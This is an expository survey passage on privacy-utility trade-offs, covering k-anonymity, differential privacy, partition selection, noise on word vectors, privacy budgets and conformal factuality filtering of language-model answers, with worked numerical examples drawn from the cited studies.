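Aggarwal (2005), in *On k-Anonymity and the Curse of Dimensionality*, examined what happens as the number of attributes grows. He considered generalising each attribute so coarsely that a range covers half of all people. With d independent attributes, a person has a (½)^d chance of falling in any particular cell. For 300 million people, roughly the US population at the time, 28 attributes create 268 million cells, or barely more than one person per cell. By his formula, the probability that an occupied cell contains at least two people, the weakest protection k-anonymity can offer, is over 99% with 25 attributes, 46% with 28 and under 1% with 35. Using the world's population instead delays this drop by only four or five attributes.

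Choosing the groups more carefully does not keep the data useful. Aggarwal considered merging each record with its nearest neighbour, and measured the information lost as the distance between the two records divided by the greatest distance in the dataset. He proved that, for evenly spread data, this ratio approaches 1 as attributes are added. With very many attributes, a record's nearest neighbour is almost as far away as its farthest one, so merging even the closest pair loses almost as much information as merging the most distant pair.

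He also tested artificial data with more structure. In 10,000 clustered records, more clusters helped, but almost every record failed 2-anonymity once there were more than 45 attributes. In simulated shopping baskets, the share of protected customers dropped quickly when an attacker might know about 15 to 20 items. He concluded that publishers of such data must either suppress most of it or give up the anonymity they wanted, and suggested that adding noise might work better.

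Aggarwal treats every attribute as something the attacker might know. Clifton and Tassa reply that real attackers rarely know so much. A publisher can assume that an attacker knows at most L attributes of any person, and require only that every combination of L values in the table occurs in at least K records. The publisher can also treat fewer attributes as quasi-identifiers, or release several small tables for different purposes.

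These remedies preserve utility, but privacy can fail suddenly if the publisher misjudges what attackers know. *Anonymization*, a review of the field, warns that the protection often collapses if the attacker knows just one more attribute. It adds that two k-anonymous tables made from the same data may not be k-anonymous when combined.

### Brickell and Shmatikov's comparison with simple deletion

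The share of records that survive is a poor measure of what researchers can still learn from them. In *The Cost of Privacy*, Brickell and Shmatikov (2008) measured this directly and compared the result with simply deleting either all the quasi-identifiers or the sensitive attribute. Either deletion fully stops an attacker who knows only the quasi-identifiers from linking people to sensitive values, so generalising is worthwhile only if it leaves the data more useful than deletion does.

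The tests used the Adult dataset, a standard set of 45,222 records with attributes such as age, education, occupation, marital status and salary. In one test, the quasi-identifiers were age, sex and race, the sensitive attribute was occupation, and the researcher wanted to predict marital status. In another, the quasi-identifiers were age, occupation and education, the sensitive attribute was marital status, and the researcher wanted to predict salary.

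Privacy loss was the rise in an attacker's accuracy at guessing a person's sensitive value. The attacker guessed the most common value in the person's group, and the baseline was guessing the most common value in the whole table. Utility gain was the rise in the accuracy of a trained classifier over the better of the two crude deletions. The attacker's baseline for occupation was 13.3%, and the different rules allowed these gains:

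| Protection | Rise in the attacker's accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | 10.3 |
| k = 10 | 9.6 |
| k = 100 | 9.1 |
| k = 1,000 | 8.9 |
| t = 0.4 | 9.2 |
| t = 0.3 | 8.6 |
| t = 0.2 | 4.0 |
| All quasi-identifiers deleted | 0 |

Even groups of 1,000 hardly hindered the attacker, because k-anonymity allows everyone in a group to have similar occupations. Researchers gained nothing from the anonymised tables, since classifiers trained on them predicted marital status less accurately than the 69.3% achieved after simply deleting occupation. Brickell and Shmatikov concluded that even a small improvement in privacy requires the "almost complete destruction of the data-mining utility".

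That wording is too strong for this test. A classifier trained on the original data reached only 69.5%, so an anonymised table could have added at most 0.2 percentage points. The result shows that this task hardly depended on occupation. Predicting salary left a little more room for improvement, with an accuracy of about 82.8% on intact data and 80.7% after deleting marital status.

Brickell and Shmatikov also showed that the collapse can be avoided in principle. They built an artificial table from coin flips in which suppressing one attribute gave perfect privacy and still let a researcher work out everything of interest. They doubted that real data often behave like this.

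### Li and Li's reply

Li and Li (2009), in *On the Tradeoff Between Privacy and Utility in Data Publishing*, rejected comparing the attacker's gain with the researcher's. If both start with the same knowledge and use the same methods, and the same discovery counts equally as harm and as benefit, the two gains are equal by definition. Brickell and Shmatikov avoided this tie by giving the researcher extra attributes that the attacker lacked. The researcher could therefore predict well even from the crude table and had little left to gain, while the attacker started with almost no information. According to Li and Li, Brickell and Shmatikov's conclusion follows from these definitions without any experiment.

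This is a good objection to the tests in which both sides predicted the sensitive attribute. It is weaker against the tests in which the researcher predicted something else, such as salary. Li and Li do not discuss those tests.

Li and Li also argued that the same information can affect privacy and utility differently. Suppose a table shows that half the people near a small town have cancer. This may make insurance harder for residents to get, but it may also lead someone to find and remove a source of pollution. If a group contains only two people and one has cancer, each person's probability of having cancer is again 50%, but society learns nothing useful. Because privacy must hold for each person, Li and Li count the worst case. By that standard, Brickell and Shmatikov's averages understated the harm. Utility adds up across many findings and benefits people who are not in the data. False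 conclusions can also harm a person, but they are useless for research, so utility has to be measured against the original data.

Li and Li used the same Adult dataset, with occupation as the sensitive attribute, and measured two losses:

privacy loss = the largest value, over all people, of JS(mix in the whole table, mix in the person's group)

utility loss = the average, over all large populations, of JS(true mix, mix reconstructed from the anonymised table)

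JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two mixes of occupations are identical. A large population was any set, such as men over 40, that made up at least 5% of the records. Li and Li borrowed a method from investment theory, where risk and return also have no common unit. They plotted the two losses against each other and advised publishers to consider only tables that no other table beats on both losses.

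Deleting all quasi-identifiers gave a utility loss of 0.05. Every anonymised table had a utility loss below 0.04, and many were below 0.02. t-closeness, with t between 0.075 and 0.15, offered the best trade-off between privacy and utility. For comparison, exposing one person's exact occupation is a privacy loss of 0.49 to 0.69.

### What survives of each side

Li and Li show that anonymised tables can answer questions about large groups better than crude deletion can, so the claim of "almost complete destruction" does not hold in general. But the benefit shrinks under strong protection. At k = 5,000, privacy loss was 0.086 and utility loss was 0.029, so the table kept only about two fifths of what deletion would have lost. Their measure also excludes populations smaller than 5% of the records, which suppression affects most. They left out classification because they accepted that its usefulness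 is limited once a publisher prevents attackers from inferring sensitive values.

Brickell and Shmatikov argue convincingly that k-anonymity alone does little to stop such inferences, and that a publisher should check that an anonymised table works better than simple deletion for a real task. Their larger claim depends on the task, and they chose tasks where there was very little usefulness to lose.

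Usefulness also collapsed in Li and Li's experiment, though they mention this only when explaining their choice of settings. One of the rules they tested, Brickell and Shmatikov's own, keeps the share of every sensitive value in each group within a factor of e^δ of its share in the whole table. For any δ below 1, Li and Li's program put all the records into a single group, which is no better than deleting the quasi-identifiers, so they started their tests at 1. The rule is demanding because every occupation has to appear in every group. Only about 14 of the 45,222 people were in the armed forces, so even a very loose version allows no more than about 14 groups. Brickell and Shmatikov's program, working with different quasi-identifiers, still formed separate groups at δ = 0.8, so the rule alone does not determine where the collapse happens.

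### Health records and text

Mawji, Longstaff and colleagues (2022), in *A proposed de-identification framework for a cohort of children*, recorded a sudden change in the number of failing records while preparing data on 1,750 children treated at a Ugandan hospital. They required groups of at least 15 look-alikes, and every record failed even after they had removed 45 of the 53 quasi-identifiers. Generalising district, diagnosis and length of stay still left 1,749 records failing, but also putting ages into one-year bands cut the number to 384. Age had 620 distinct values, or about three children for each, so groups of 15 were very unlikely to form until the team coarsened it. Restoring the exact ages would reduce the share of records that pass from 78% to almost zero.

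Usefulness also falls in steps when software blanks out whole columns. In a test on a stroke dataset, *An Open Source Python Library for Anonymizing Sensitive Data* reports that two quasi-identifiers were entirely blanked out at k = 2, three at k = 5 and six at k = 10.

Suppressing values in a small share of records can still remove many of the distinct values in a dataset. Kamdje Wabo, Sokolowski and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Anonymization-Induced Clinical Data Quality Loss*, anonymised 719,387 hospital stays, using only diagnosis and length of stay as quasi-identifiers. The program blanked out both values in 0.8% of stays at k = 5 and 2.6% at k = 15. Yet the number of distinct diagnosis codes fell from 7,715 to 4,814 at k = 5 and 3,256 at k = 15, because rare codes were the first to disappear.

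Length of stay followed a different pattern, with nearly all the damage done by k = 5. The program replaced each stay with the average of a cluster of similar stays, which cut the standard deviation from 9.7 days to about 3.3 at k = 5. Raising k to 15 changed almost nothing more. Diagnosis now appeared to explain 83% of the variation in length of stay instead of 29%, because averaging had removed most of the other variation. The ranking of diagnoses by length of stay remained largely correct. Kamdje Wabo and colleagues designed this as a worst case, in which the program altered the outcome they then analysed.

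In *A case study comparing anonymized and synthetic health insurance claims data*, Halilovic, Meurers and colleagues (2026) tried to repeat a drug-safety study with 1,727 patients and 39 attributes. They used lenient settings of k = 2 and t = 0.5. When they protected all the attributes, they lost 36% of the records but 45 of the 48 cases of major bleeding. None of the three remaining cases was in the smaller treatment group, so they could not compare the two drug types. The average age of the patients barely changed, which shows that a simple check can miss such a loss. The same problem occurred in the Ugandan table, where suppression removed the answer about urgent referral for only 9% of children but reduced the number marked as urgent from 99 to 9.

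Halilovic and colleagues then protected only the attributes that a risk assessment had flagged, as Clifton and Tassa recommend. This kept 19 bleeding cases, enough for a rough estimate. Simulated attacks by someone who knew only the flagged attributes had little success against either table. An attacker who knew all the attributes did somewhat better against the more useful table, especially at inferring high blood pressure. *Statistical biases due to anonymization evaluated in an open clinical dataset* similarly found that the bias in a reduced set of COVID-19 patient data may be acceptably small for specific uses, but warned against assuming the same for other datasets.

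Free text has no columns to generalise. *Adaptive Text Anonymization* (2026) explains that publishers of text often settle for a weaker standard, based on what an attacker with background knowledge can infer. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) tested a system in which a language model rewrites transcripts and checks them against attempts to identify the speakers. The rewritten text kept 72% to 76% of its utility, measured by how much factual content could still be recovered, while attackers identified zero to seven of 53 people. The system avoids the collapse seen in tables, but it does not guarantee k-anonymity, and a stronger attacker might identify more people.

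## Adding noise to protect individuals

k-anonymity can fail when an attacker knows one attribute more than the publisher expected. Differential privacy makes no assumption about what the attacker knows. It limits how much a published result can depend on any one person, and publishers usually meet that limit by adding random noise. Whether usefulness then fades or collapses depends on what they add the noise to.

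### Epsilon and the noisy count

Let M be a program that turns a dataset into a published result. M is differentially private if, for any two datasets A and B that differ in one person's record, and for any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(A) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(B) is in S]

Epsilon (ε) limits how much one person's record can change the probability of a result. At ε = 0.1, the record can make a result at most 1.11 times as likely, and an attacker who starts out 50% sure that the person is in the data can end up at most 52% sure. At ε = 1, those limits rise to 2.7 times and 73%. At ε = 10, the attacker can become up to 99.995% sure, so there is almost no protection. The definition does not specify which epsilon to use, so the US Census Bureau had to choose its own.

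A count is the simplest statistic to protect. Adding or removing one person changes it by at most 1, so the publisher can add noise from a Laplace distribution of scale 1/ε, with density (ε/2) × e^(−ε|x|). Shifting this curve sideways by 1 changes its height at any point by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition requires. The average size of the noise is 1/ε, and the chance that it exceeds t in either direction is e^(−εt). At ε = 0.1, the published count is off by 10 on average, and by more than 30 about one time in twenty.

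In local differential privacy, people add noise to their own data before sending it to anyone. Zheng and Hu give a small example in *Quantifying Classifier Utility under Local Differential Privacy*. A classifier gives the right label to any input between 0.2 and 0.8, and a user whose true value is 0.5 adds Laplace noise of scale 1/ε. The label stays right if the noise is smaller than 0.3 in either direction, which has probability 1 − e^(−0.3ε). This probability falls gradually, from 95% at ε = 10 to 78% at ε = 5 and 45% at ε = 2.

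### Small counts go first

The noise is the same size whether the true count is 10 or 10,000, so as the noise increases, counts of small groups lose their utility long before counts of large ones. Utility here means the chance that a published count is within 10% of the true count.

| True count | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% |
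| 100 | 100% | 63% | 10% |
| 10 | 63% | 10% | 1% |

Each entry depends only on epsilon multiplied by the count. For any single count, utility falls from 90% to 10% as epsilon shrinks by a factor of 22, so the loss is gradual. But someone who checks only the national total will see no damage at ε = 0.01, even though the figures for every village of 100 people are already noise.

The loss can be sharper when researchers want to know which of many quantities differ from zero. Butucea, Dubois and Saumard (2023), in *Phase transitions for support recovery under local differential privacy*, proved a result of this kind. Each of n people holds d measurements. Most of the measurements average zero across the population, a few average at least some amount a, and the researcher has to find those few. Suppose each person adds noise to each measurement separately. The d measurements must share one epsilon,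 so each gets ε/d, and the data are worth only as much as an effective sample of

N = n × ε² / d²

When N is below about 1, nobody can find the right measurements, however large a is. When N is well above the logarithm of d, recovery succeeds if a is above a critical value and fails if a is below it. This critical value is known up to a logarithmic factor.

With a million people and 100 measurements, N is 100 at ε = 1 and only 1 at ε = 0.1. The theorem gives the scale of these boundaries without exact constants, but it places the change from possible to impossible somewhere in that tenfold range. Without privacy, a strong enough signal would show up in a single person's data, but under local differential privacy a stronger signal stops helping because the definition limits how much any value, however extreme, can change what a person sends. Butucea and colleagues show that methods that act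 on all of a person's measurements together, rather than on each separately, have an effective sample d times larger, which would move the boundary in this example to around ε = 0.01.

Principal component analysis, which looks for the few directions in which data vary most, has a similar threshold. *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Differentially Private PCA* (2025) studies a private version with a setting β, where β = 0 gives pure noise. As β rises, the method picks up the k directions one at a time. The error measured by the Frobenius norm improves in k stages, but the error measured by the spectral norm stays exactly at its pure-noise value until the method has captured the last direction. An analyst using the spectral norm would therefore judge the output worthless at settings where it already contained most of the directions. Both errors change continuously with β, although the slopes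 of their curves change abruptly at some points.

Protection can also change abruptly. *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy* (Cairney-Leeming and Bombari, 2026) examines attacks that try to rebuild the original records from a published model. It expresses the privacy budget as ρ, which is related to epsilon. The paper proves that when ρ is far below the number of dimensions in the data, no attack can reconstruct the records for a class of datasets. When ρ is far above that number, a simple attack on a private linear regression works. If the data really occupy only s dimensions, the boundary drops to about s. A publisher worried only about reconstruction gains little by setting ρ far below that boundary, and doing so makes the model less useful. Protecting against other attacks, such as working out whether someone is in the data, may still require a smaller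 budget.

### Minimum counts for listing a category

Adding noise to a count does not protect someone when the category's name identifies them. If a table of search queries includes a query that only one person typed, changing its count from 1 to 4 does not hide that person. Publishers therefore add noise to each count and list a category only if the noisy count passes a threshold, a procedure researchers call partition selection.

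A threshold cannot meet the strict definition, because a category with one member always has some chance of passing. Publishers use a looser version that adds a small number δ to the right-hand side of the inequality. If each person belongs to one category and the noise is Laplace, the threshold is

τ = 1 + ln(1 / 2δ) / ε

A single-member category passes the threshold τ only if the noise exceeds τ − 1, which happens with probability ½ × e^(−ε(τ − 1)), which equals δ. The threshold therefore keeps items that only the extra person has off the list with probability at least 1 − δ, and when the list contains no such item, the noise alone protects that person. *DP-SIPS* (2023) uses the same two-part argument with Gaussian noise.

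Suppose two catalogues each have 1,000 categories and about 75,000 people, and δ is 1 in 100,000. In the long-tailed catalogue, the most common category has 10,000 members, the second 5,000, the third 3,333, and so on down to 10. In the even catalogue, every category has 75 members.

| Epsilon | Threshold | Long tail: categories listed | Long tail: people whose category is listed | Even: categories listed |
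|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.8 | 85% | 98% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 22.6 | 45% | 89% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 55.1 | 18% | 77% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 109.2 | 9% | 68% | 2% |
| 0.05 | 217.4 | 5% | 59% | under 0.1% |

The long-tailed catalogue shrinks roughly in proportion to epsilon, because each rise in the threshold removes a few more categories. The even catalogue is untouched until the threshold reaches 75, and then it loses nearly all its categories over a narrow range. The share listed falls from 90% to 10% as epsilon drops from 0.17 to 0.12. A publisher who tested ε = 0.2 would see 99% of the categories survive and have no warning of the loss at 0.1. School classes, or survey areas drawn to hold equal populations, come close to this even pattern.

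How much the long tail matters depends on how usefulness is measured. *Scalable Private Partition Selection via Adaptive Weighting* (2025) states the goal as listing as many items as possible, and by that measure the catalogue has lost 91% of its value at ε = 0.1. For someone who cares about what most people do, it has lost about a third.

A cleverer rule can delay the collapse of the even catalogue but cannot prevent it. Write π(n) for the chance of listing a category with n members. The definition of differential privacy, applied to a category with and without its last member, gives two limits:

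π(n) ≤ e^ε × π(n − 1) + δ

1 − π(n − 1) ≤ e^ε × (1 − π(n)) + δ

The best rule starts at π(0) = 0 and raises the chance of listing a category as fast as both limits allow. *Optimal partition selection with Rényi differential privacy* (2026), which uses a related privacy definition, calls a rule optimal if no other rule under the same constraint is more likely to list a category of any size. On the even catalogue, the best rule lists 17% of categories at ε = 0.1 instead of 2%, but still under 1% at ε = 0.05. *TraVaS* (2022) applies an optimal rule to event logs, where each category is the full sequence of steps in a case. A small difference can make a sequence unique, so such a log may have a great many categories near the bottom of the range.

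### Noise on word vectors

Noise can also be added to text, because language software represents each word as a vector, a list of perhaps 300 numbers, and places words with similar meanings close together. A widely used method adds noise to a word's vector and outputs the word nearest to the result. This method satisfies a variant of differential privacy called metric privacy, or d_X-privacy, which replaces the bound e^ε with e^(ε × distance), where distance is measured between the vectors of the two words being compared. The closer the two words are, the harder it is to tell from the output which one was the original.

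The probability density of a noise vector is proportional to e^(−ε × length). In d dimensions there is far more volume at large distances than at small ones, so the length follows a gamma distribution with mean d/ε and standard deviation √d/ε. The standard deviation is 1/√d of the mean, or about 6% when d is 300. With d = 300 and ε = 10, nearly every noise vector is between 25 and 35 units long.

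It would be natural to conclude that each word has its own tipping point, where the noise becomes long enough to reach the neighbouring words, and that the word flips from kept to replaced within a band of epsilon only a few percent wide. Asghar, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *$d_X$-Privacy for Text and the Curse of Dimensionality*, show that the length alone does not decide this. The method keeps the original word w if, for every other word x,

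r × cos θ < ½ × (distance from w to x)

where r is the length of the noise and θ is the angle between the noise and the line from w to x. In 300 dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given line. At ε = 10 the noise is about 30 units long, but the part of it that points towards any one neighbour has a standard deviation of only 1.7. A neighbour 6 units away overtakes the original word just 4% of the time.

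The narrow band therefore comes from having so many candidates, and a single neighbour would not produce one. If 1,000 words lay 6 units away in unrelated directions, the method would keep the original word about 99% of the time at ε = 25, about three quarters of the time at ε = 20 and about 3% of the time at ε = 15. The steady length of the noise helps keep the band narrow but does not create it.

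Asghar and colleagues observed this flip when they ran the method on 5,000 randomly chosen words with several sets of word vectors. At small values of epsilon it returned distant, unrelated words, and at large values it returned the original word. It seldom returned any of the 100 nearest neighbours at any setting. With one-dimensional data, the same kind of noise mostly gives close neighbours at intermediate values of epsilon. That range would be the useful one for text, since a synonym hides the original word and keeps the meaning. Text lacks it because a word's nearest neighbour is far away and only slightly closer than thousands of other words, so noise strong enough to reach the nearest neighbour can reach the others just as easily. Asghar and colleagues compare this to adding noise to the locations of US residents. Someone in Kansas lands in a neighbouring state, but someone in Hawaii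 usually lands in the ocean, where the nearest state is still Hawaii. In 300 dimensions, nearly every word is isolated in the way Hawaii is.

Their curves average over words with different tipping points, so they do not show the width of the band for a single word. Averaging also makes the loss more gradual for a document. In their example, a 35-word medical note with 100-dimensional vectors at ε = 10, the method kept 15 words and replaced 20. "Depression" became "evanston", while "Maria", "diagnosed" and "medication" stayed unchanged, so the note became less useful without protecting the patient well. Asghar and colleagues added a processing step after the noise, which made close neighbours appear as expected and improved the trade-off.

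An earlier test of the method looked much more encouraging. *Privacy- and Utility-Preserving Textual Analysis via Calibrated Multivariate Perturbations* (2019) reports a utility loss of under 2% over a range of epsilon when training classifiers to sort text into two groups. Such a classifier needs only a few telling words. Asghar and colleagues note that earlier experiments left a rather high share of words unmodified, so a small loss may be partly due to the noise having changed little.

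A gap in the middle also appears when noise is added to a language model's hidden states, the vectors it computes as it processes text. These vectors contain enough information to recover the input, so a company that stores them is in effect storing its users' text. In *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, Bell (2026) tested 1,536 ways of shaping Gaussian noise and found none that gave both moderate utility and moderate privacy against an attacker who knew the shape of the noise. On the model Mistral-7B, one design cut a simpler attacker's success rate from over 90% to 7% with the same loss of utility, but the informed attacker succeeded every time. Bell did achieve moderate utility and privacy together by training a new kind of model from scratch, with its memory split in two, though it predicted text somewhat less well.

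### Privacy budgets that run out

Every answer about a dataset reveals a little about the people in it, and these privacy losses add up. Ten answers, each with ε = 0.1, together satisfy differential privacy with ε = 1. An operator who has promised a total ε of no more than 1 must therefore refuse the eleventh question after answering the tenth in full.

The number of answers changes in small, equal steps as the total privacy budget changes. The abrupt loss happens over time, when the budget runs out, and the operator can make it more gradual. If each answer uses half of the remaining budget, the budget never runs out, but the noise doubles with every question. The tenth answer has more than 500 times as much noise as the first, so later answers still soon become useless.

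The number of answers a privacy budget allows depends heavily on what information the stopping rule can use. Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon (2026) prove how large the difference can be in *An Information Hierarchy of Privacy Filters and Odometers*. In this field, a privacy filter is a rule that decides when to stop answering, and an odometer is a running upper estimate of the privacy lost so far. They distinguish three levels of information. At the lowest level, a rule can use only the plan drawn up before the first question. At the middle level, it can also use which noise mechanism is about to be applied in each round, and at the highest level, it can use the actual questions and answers as well. They measure utility as the average number of answers allowed after discarding the runs with the most answers, up to a share δ of all runs. The definition with δ places no limit on privacy loss in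 that small a share of cases, so a rule could otherwise inflate its score by answering without end in them.

To separate the lower two levels, they built a process in which each answer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making the next mechanism reveal the entire database. The allowed failure probability δ is one in a billion. A rule based only on the plan can't detect when the dangerous mechanism is next. A second answer would carry a risk a million times larger than allowed, so the rule must almost always stop after the first, and its utility is at most 1.001 answers. A rule with access to each mechanism before it runs can continue until the dangerous one is next and then stop, so its utility is at least 631 answers.

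A second process separates the upper two levels. Each round has a small chance of causing any privacy loss, and only the answer shows whether it did. A rule that uses the answers can stop at the first real loss and achieves at least 415, compared with at most 1.54 for any rule that uses only the mechanisms. Taylor and colleagues can make both gaps as large as they like by making the rare event rarer.

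These processes were designed to produce large gaps, and an ordinary statistical database probably has no mechanism that reveals everything once in a thousand rounds. Many existing stopping rules already work at the middle level, since they add up the declared privacy loss of each mechanism as it is used. The remaining gain would have to come from looking at the answers, which is hard to do safely. If the decision to stop depends on the answers, stopping can itself reveal information, and some natural rules based on the actual loss so far break the privacy guarantee.

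Randomness can help at every level of information. Taylor and colleagues describe cases in which the definition permits a risky answer only with a certain probability. A fixed rule must refuse the answer because it has no event with the right probability on which to base the decision, so its utility is at most 1. A rule that draws a random number can allow the risky answer at the permitted rate and, when it does, allow every further answer the process offers.

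An odometer can warn an operator before the service has to stop, but only if its estimate is close to the true privacy loss. In another constructed process, an odometer given only the plan overestimated the loss by an amount that grew as t^(3/2), where t is the number of rounds, while the estimate of one with access to the mechanisms stayed within a fixed distance of the true loss. An operator relying on the first odometer would shut the service down long before the privacy budget was spent.

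### The best achievable trade-off

The sudden losses with word vectors and minimum counts come from how those particular methods work. Information theorists have studied the trade-off between privacy and usefulness for the best possible method, chosen with full knowledge of the data's statistics.

*Estimation Efficiency Under Privacy Constraints* (Asoodeh, Diaz and colleagues, 2019) models a person who has private information X, such as political leaning, and useful information Y, such as browsing history, that is correlated with X. A randomised method turns Y into a released value Z. Privacy loss is the chance that someone who sees Z guesses X correctly, and utility is the chance that they guess Y correctly. U*(c) is the highest utility that any method can reach while keeping privacy loss at or below c.

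Asoodeh and colleagues prove that, when X and Y have finitely many values, U* is continuous, concave and piecewise linear, so its graph is a chain of straight segments that get flatter as c increases. Concavity follows from the same mixing argument as for content filters, since a publisher can choose at random between two methods. A concave curve has no jumps in its interior, and its steepest segment is at the strict end. If a method's utility collapses midway through tightening the limit on the chance of guessing X, the method performs worse than the best one.

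The case in which X and Y each have two values can be solved exactly. Suppose 60% of people favour party A and the rest party B, each party has its own news site, and 80% of each party's supporters read their own party's site. Publishing which site everyone reads lets an observer guess the party correctly 80% of the time. Without any release, the observer would guess party A for everyone and be right 60% of the time. Between these limits, U* is a straight line:

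U*(c) = 1 − 1.4 × (0.8 − c)

At the strictest setting, c = 0.6, utility is 72%, compared with 56% for guessing the site with no release. The best method reports a randomly chosen half of site A's readers as readers of site B. People reported under site B are then equally likely to favour either party, while those reported under site A mostly favour party A. The observer therefore can't do better than guessing party A for everyone, which is right 60% of the time.

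However, this kind of protection is weak. Someone reported as a reader of site A has an 86% chance of favouring party A, up from 60%. The observer knows much more about that person, even though the observer's overall success rate has not risen.

The theorem also requires that the publisher be free to choose the set of released values. Asoodeh and colleagues warn that the curve may not be concave if Z has to use the same set of values as Y, as when a published record must look like an original one. With such a format rule, the curve could have a steep stretch in the middle that the best unrestricted method would avoid.

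### When zero leakage still leaves something useful

A stricter standard requires the released value to be statistically independent of X, so that it reveals nothing about X. Rassouli and Gündüz, in *On Perfect Privacy*, call this perfect privacy and study when the released value can still be useful. They measure both leakage and utility by mutual information, the number of bits that one variable gives about another.

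When the data can take only finitely many values, some utility remains possible if and only if the lists of probabilities for X, one list for each value of Y, are linearly dependent. This means that some weighted combination of the lists, with weights that are not all zero, adds up to zero. The lists are always dependent when Y has more possible values than X. In the example of the two news sites, the chances of favouring party A or party B are (86%, 14%) for readers of site A and (27%, 73%) for readers of site B. Neither list is a multiple of the other, so they are independent and nothing could be released under this standard, even though 72% utility was possible under the weaker one.

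*On Perfect Privacy and Maximal Correlation* (Rassouli and Gündüz, 2017) gives an example in which the private data, X, has two possible values and the useful data, Y, has four. The chance of the first value of X is 30%, 80%, 50% or 40%, depending on Y, and 46.25% overall. The best method releases one of three labels. One label covers people with the first and third values of Y in proportions of about 19 to 81, so their 30% and 50% chances average to 46.25%. The other two labels mix other pairs of values to give the same average. Seeing a label therefore doesn't change the probability of either value of X, yet the labels provide 0.906 of the 1.75 bits of information in Y.

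With finite data, the trade-off curve between utility and leakage is continuous down to zero leakage, but it can be extremely steep there. Rassouli and Gündüz show that the slope at zero is finite when zero leakage leaves no utility, but infinite in a broad range of cases when it leaves some. In those cases, a publisher who reduces leakage from very little to none loses utility at the fastest rate on the curve.

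With continuous data, utility can jump as soon as any leakage is allowed. If X and Y are correlated and follow a joint bell curve, utility is zero at zero leakage and unlimited at any leakage above zero. If the publisher may release only one of M labels, utility still jumps from zero to its maximum of log₂ M bits. The method resembles publishing only the last digit of a very precise measurement of Y. Whatever X is, that digit is almost equally likely to be any of the ten digits, so it leaks almost nothing about X but counts as 3.3 bits of information about Y.

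Few people would have any use for the last digit, and Rassouli and Gündüz say this result makes the term "trade-off" pointless for such data. They suggest restricting the allowed methods or using another measure. Asoodeh and colleagues did both, allowing only Gaussian noise and measuring utility by how much of the variation in Y the release explains. With these changes, utility for the same bell-curve data rises linearly from zero as the leakage limit loosens, so the jump came from measuring utility in bits.

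A publisher can do better if the method uses X as well as Y, because it can then cancel the connection between them directly. Rassouli and Gündüz show that perfect privacy then leaves some utility in finite data unless X completely determines Y.

These results all limit leakage on average or in total, but a publisher may want stricter limits on some outputs than on others. Zamani, Sadeghi and Skoglund (2026), in *Privacy-Utility Trade-offs Under Multi-Level Point-Wise Leakage Constraints*, give the example of a medical report that reads "healthy", "low risk", "high risk" or "critical", with tighter limits on the last two. They find that when all the limits are small and the lists of probabilities are independent, the method with the highest utility in bits uses only the two outputs with the loosest limits. Utility is proportional to the product of those two limits, so it is zero if only one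 output may leak anything, however loose its limit. In the medical example, the report would only ever read "healthy" or "low risk", and readers could no longer rely on the literal meaning of those words.

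## Removing every statement that is not certain enough

Under the tightest limits, the medical report could use only two of its four phrases. A filter that deletes doubtful statements from a language model's answer can leave even less, because its rules always let it delete the whole answer.

Language models mix true and invented statements in the same confident tone. Conformal factuality filtering removes the doubtful ones and guarantees that, with a probability the operator chooses, such as 90%, the remaining answer contains nothing false. This target probability is written 1 − α, where α is the share of answers that may still contain a false claim. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced the method by adapting conformal prediction, a statistical technique for attaching guarantees to the output of any model.

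### How checked answers determine the cut-off

The operator first needs a calibration set of n questions with the model's answers, in which someone has checked every claim. A program, usually another language model, splits each answer into short claims and scores how likely each one is to be true. For one of their scorers, Mohri and Hashimoto asked GPT-4 the same question five more times and counted how often each claim came up again.

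For each calibration answer, the operator writes down the highest score that any false claim received. A cut-off at that score would have removed everything false from that answer. The operator then sorts these n numbers from lowest to highest and takes the one at position

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number.

This number becomes the cut-off. For each new question, the filter splits and scores the answer in the same way, deletes every claim that scores at or below the cut-off, and rejoins the rest.

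The guarantee follows from counting. If the new question comes from the same source as the calibration questions, its highest-scoring false claim is equally likely to land in any of the n + 1 places in the sorted list. The chance that it scores no higher than the k-th number is k / (n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. The guarantee holds even if the scores are inaccurate, but the filter then has to delete more claims.

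Suppose an operator has nine checked answers, and the highest-scoring false claim in each scored 0.12, 0.20, 0.31, 0.35, 0.44, 0.52, 0.60, 0.71 and 0.93 respectively. A new answer contains five claims, which score 0.97, 0.90, 0.82, 0.75 and 0.40.

| Target | Position in the list | Cut-off | Claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5th | 0.44 | 4 of 5 |
| 80% | 8th | 0.71 | 4 of 5 |
| 90% | 9th | 0.93 | 1 of 5 |
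| 91% | 10th | none | 0 of 5 |

Raising the target from 50% to 80% removes no additional claims from this answer. Raising it to 90% removes three more, only because one checked answer contained a false claim that scored 0.93. At 91%, the rule requires a tenth number but the list has only nine, so the filter deletes every claim.

### Every remaining claim has to be right

Even without that last step, strict targets are hard to meet, because one false claim spoils an answer. If an answer makes ten independent claims and each is 95% reliable, the whole answer is right only about 60% of the time. To reach 95% for the whole answer, each claim must be about 99.5% reliable (0.995^10 ≈ 0.95). The requirement is less strict when errors cluster, as they often do, for example when a model confuses two people and gets several facts wrong together.

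Raising the target from 90% to 95% halves the permitted error. As with content filters, catching the last few false claims means losing many true ones, and the loss can be estimated with the same bell-curve model. Suppose each of the ten claims has a 10% chance of being false, the scores of false claims follow N(0,1), and the scores of true claims follow the same curve shifted up by 2 for a good scorer or by 1 for a weak one. Utility here is the share of true claims that the filter keeps.

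| Target | False claims the filter must catch | True claims kept, good scorer | True claims kept, weak scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 78% | 89% | 59% |
| 90% | 90% | 77% | 40% |
| 95% | 95% | 64% | 26% |
| 99% | 99% | 37% | 9% |

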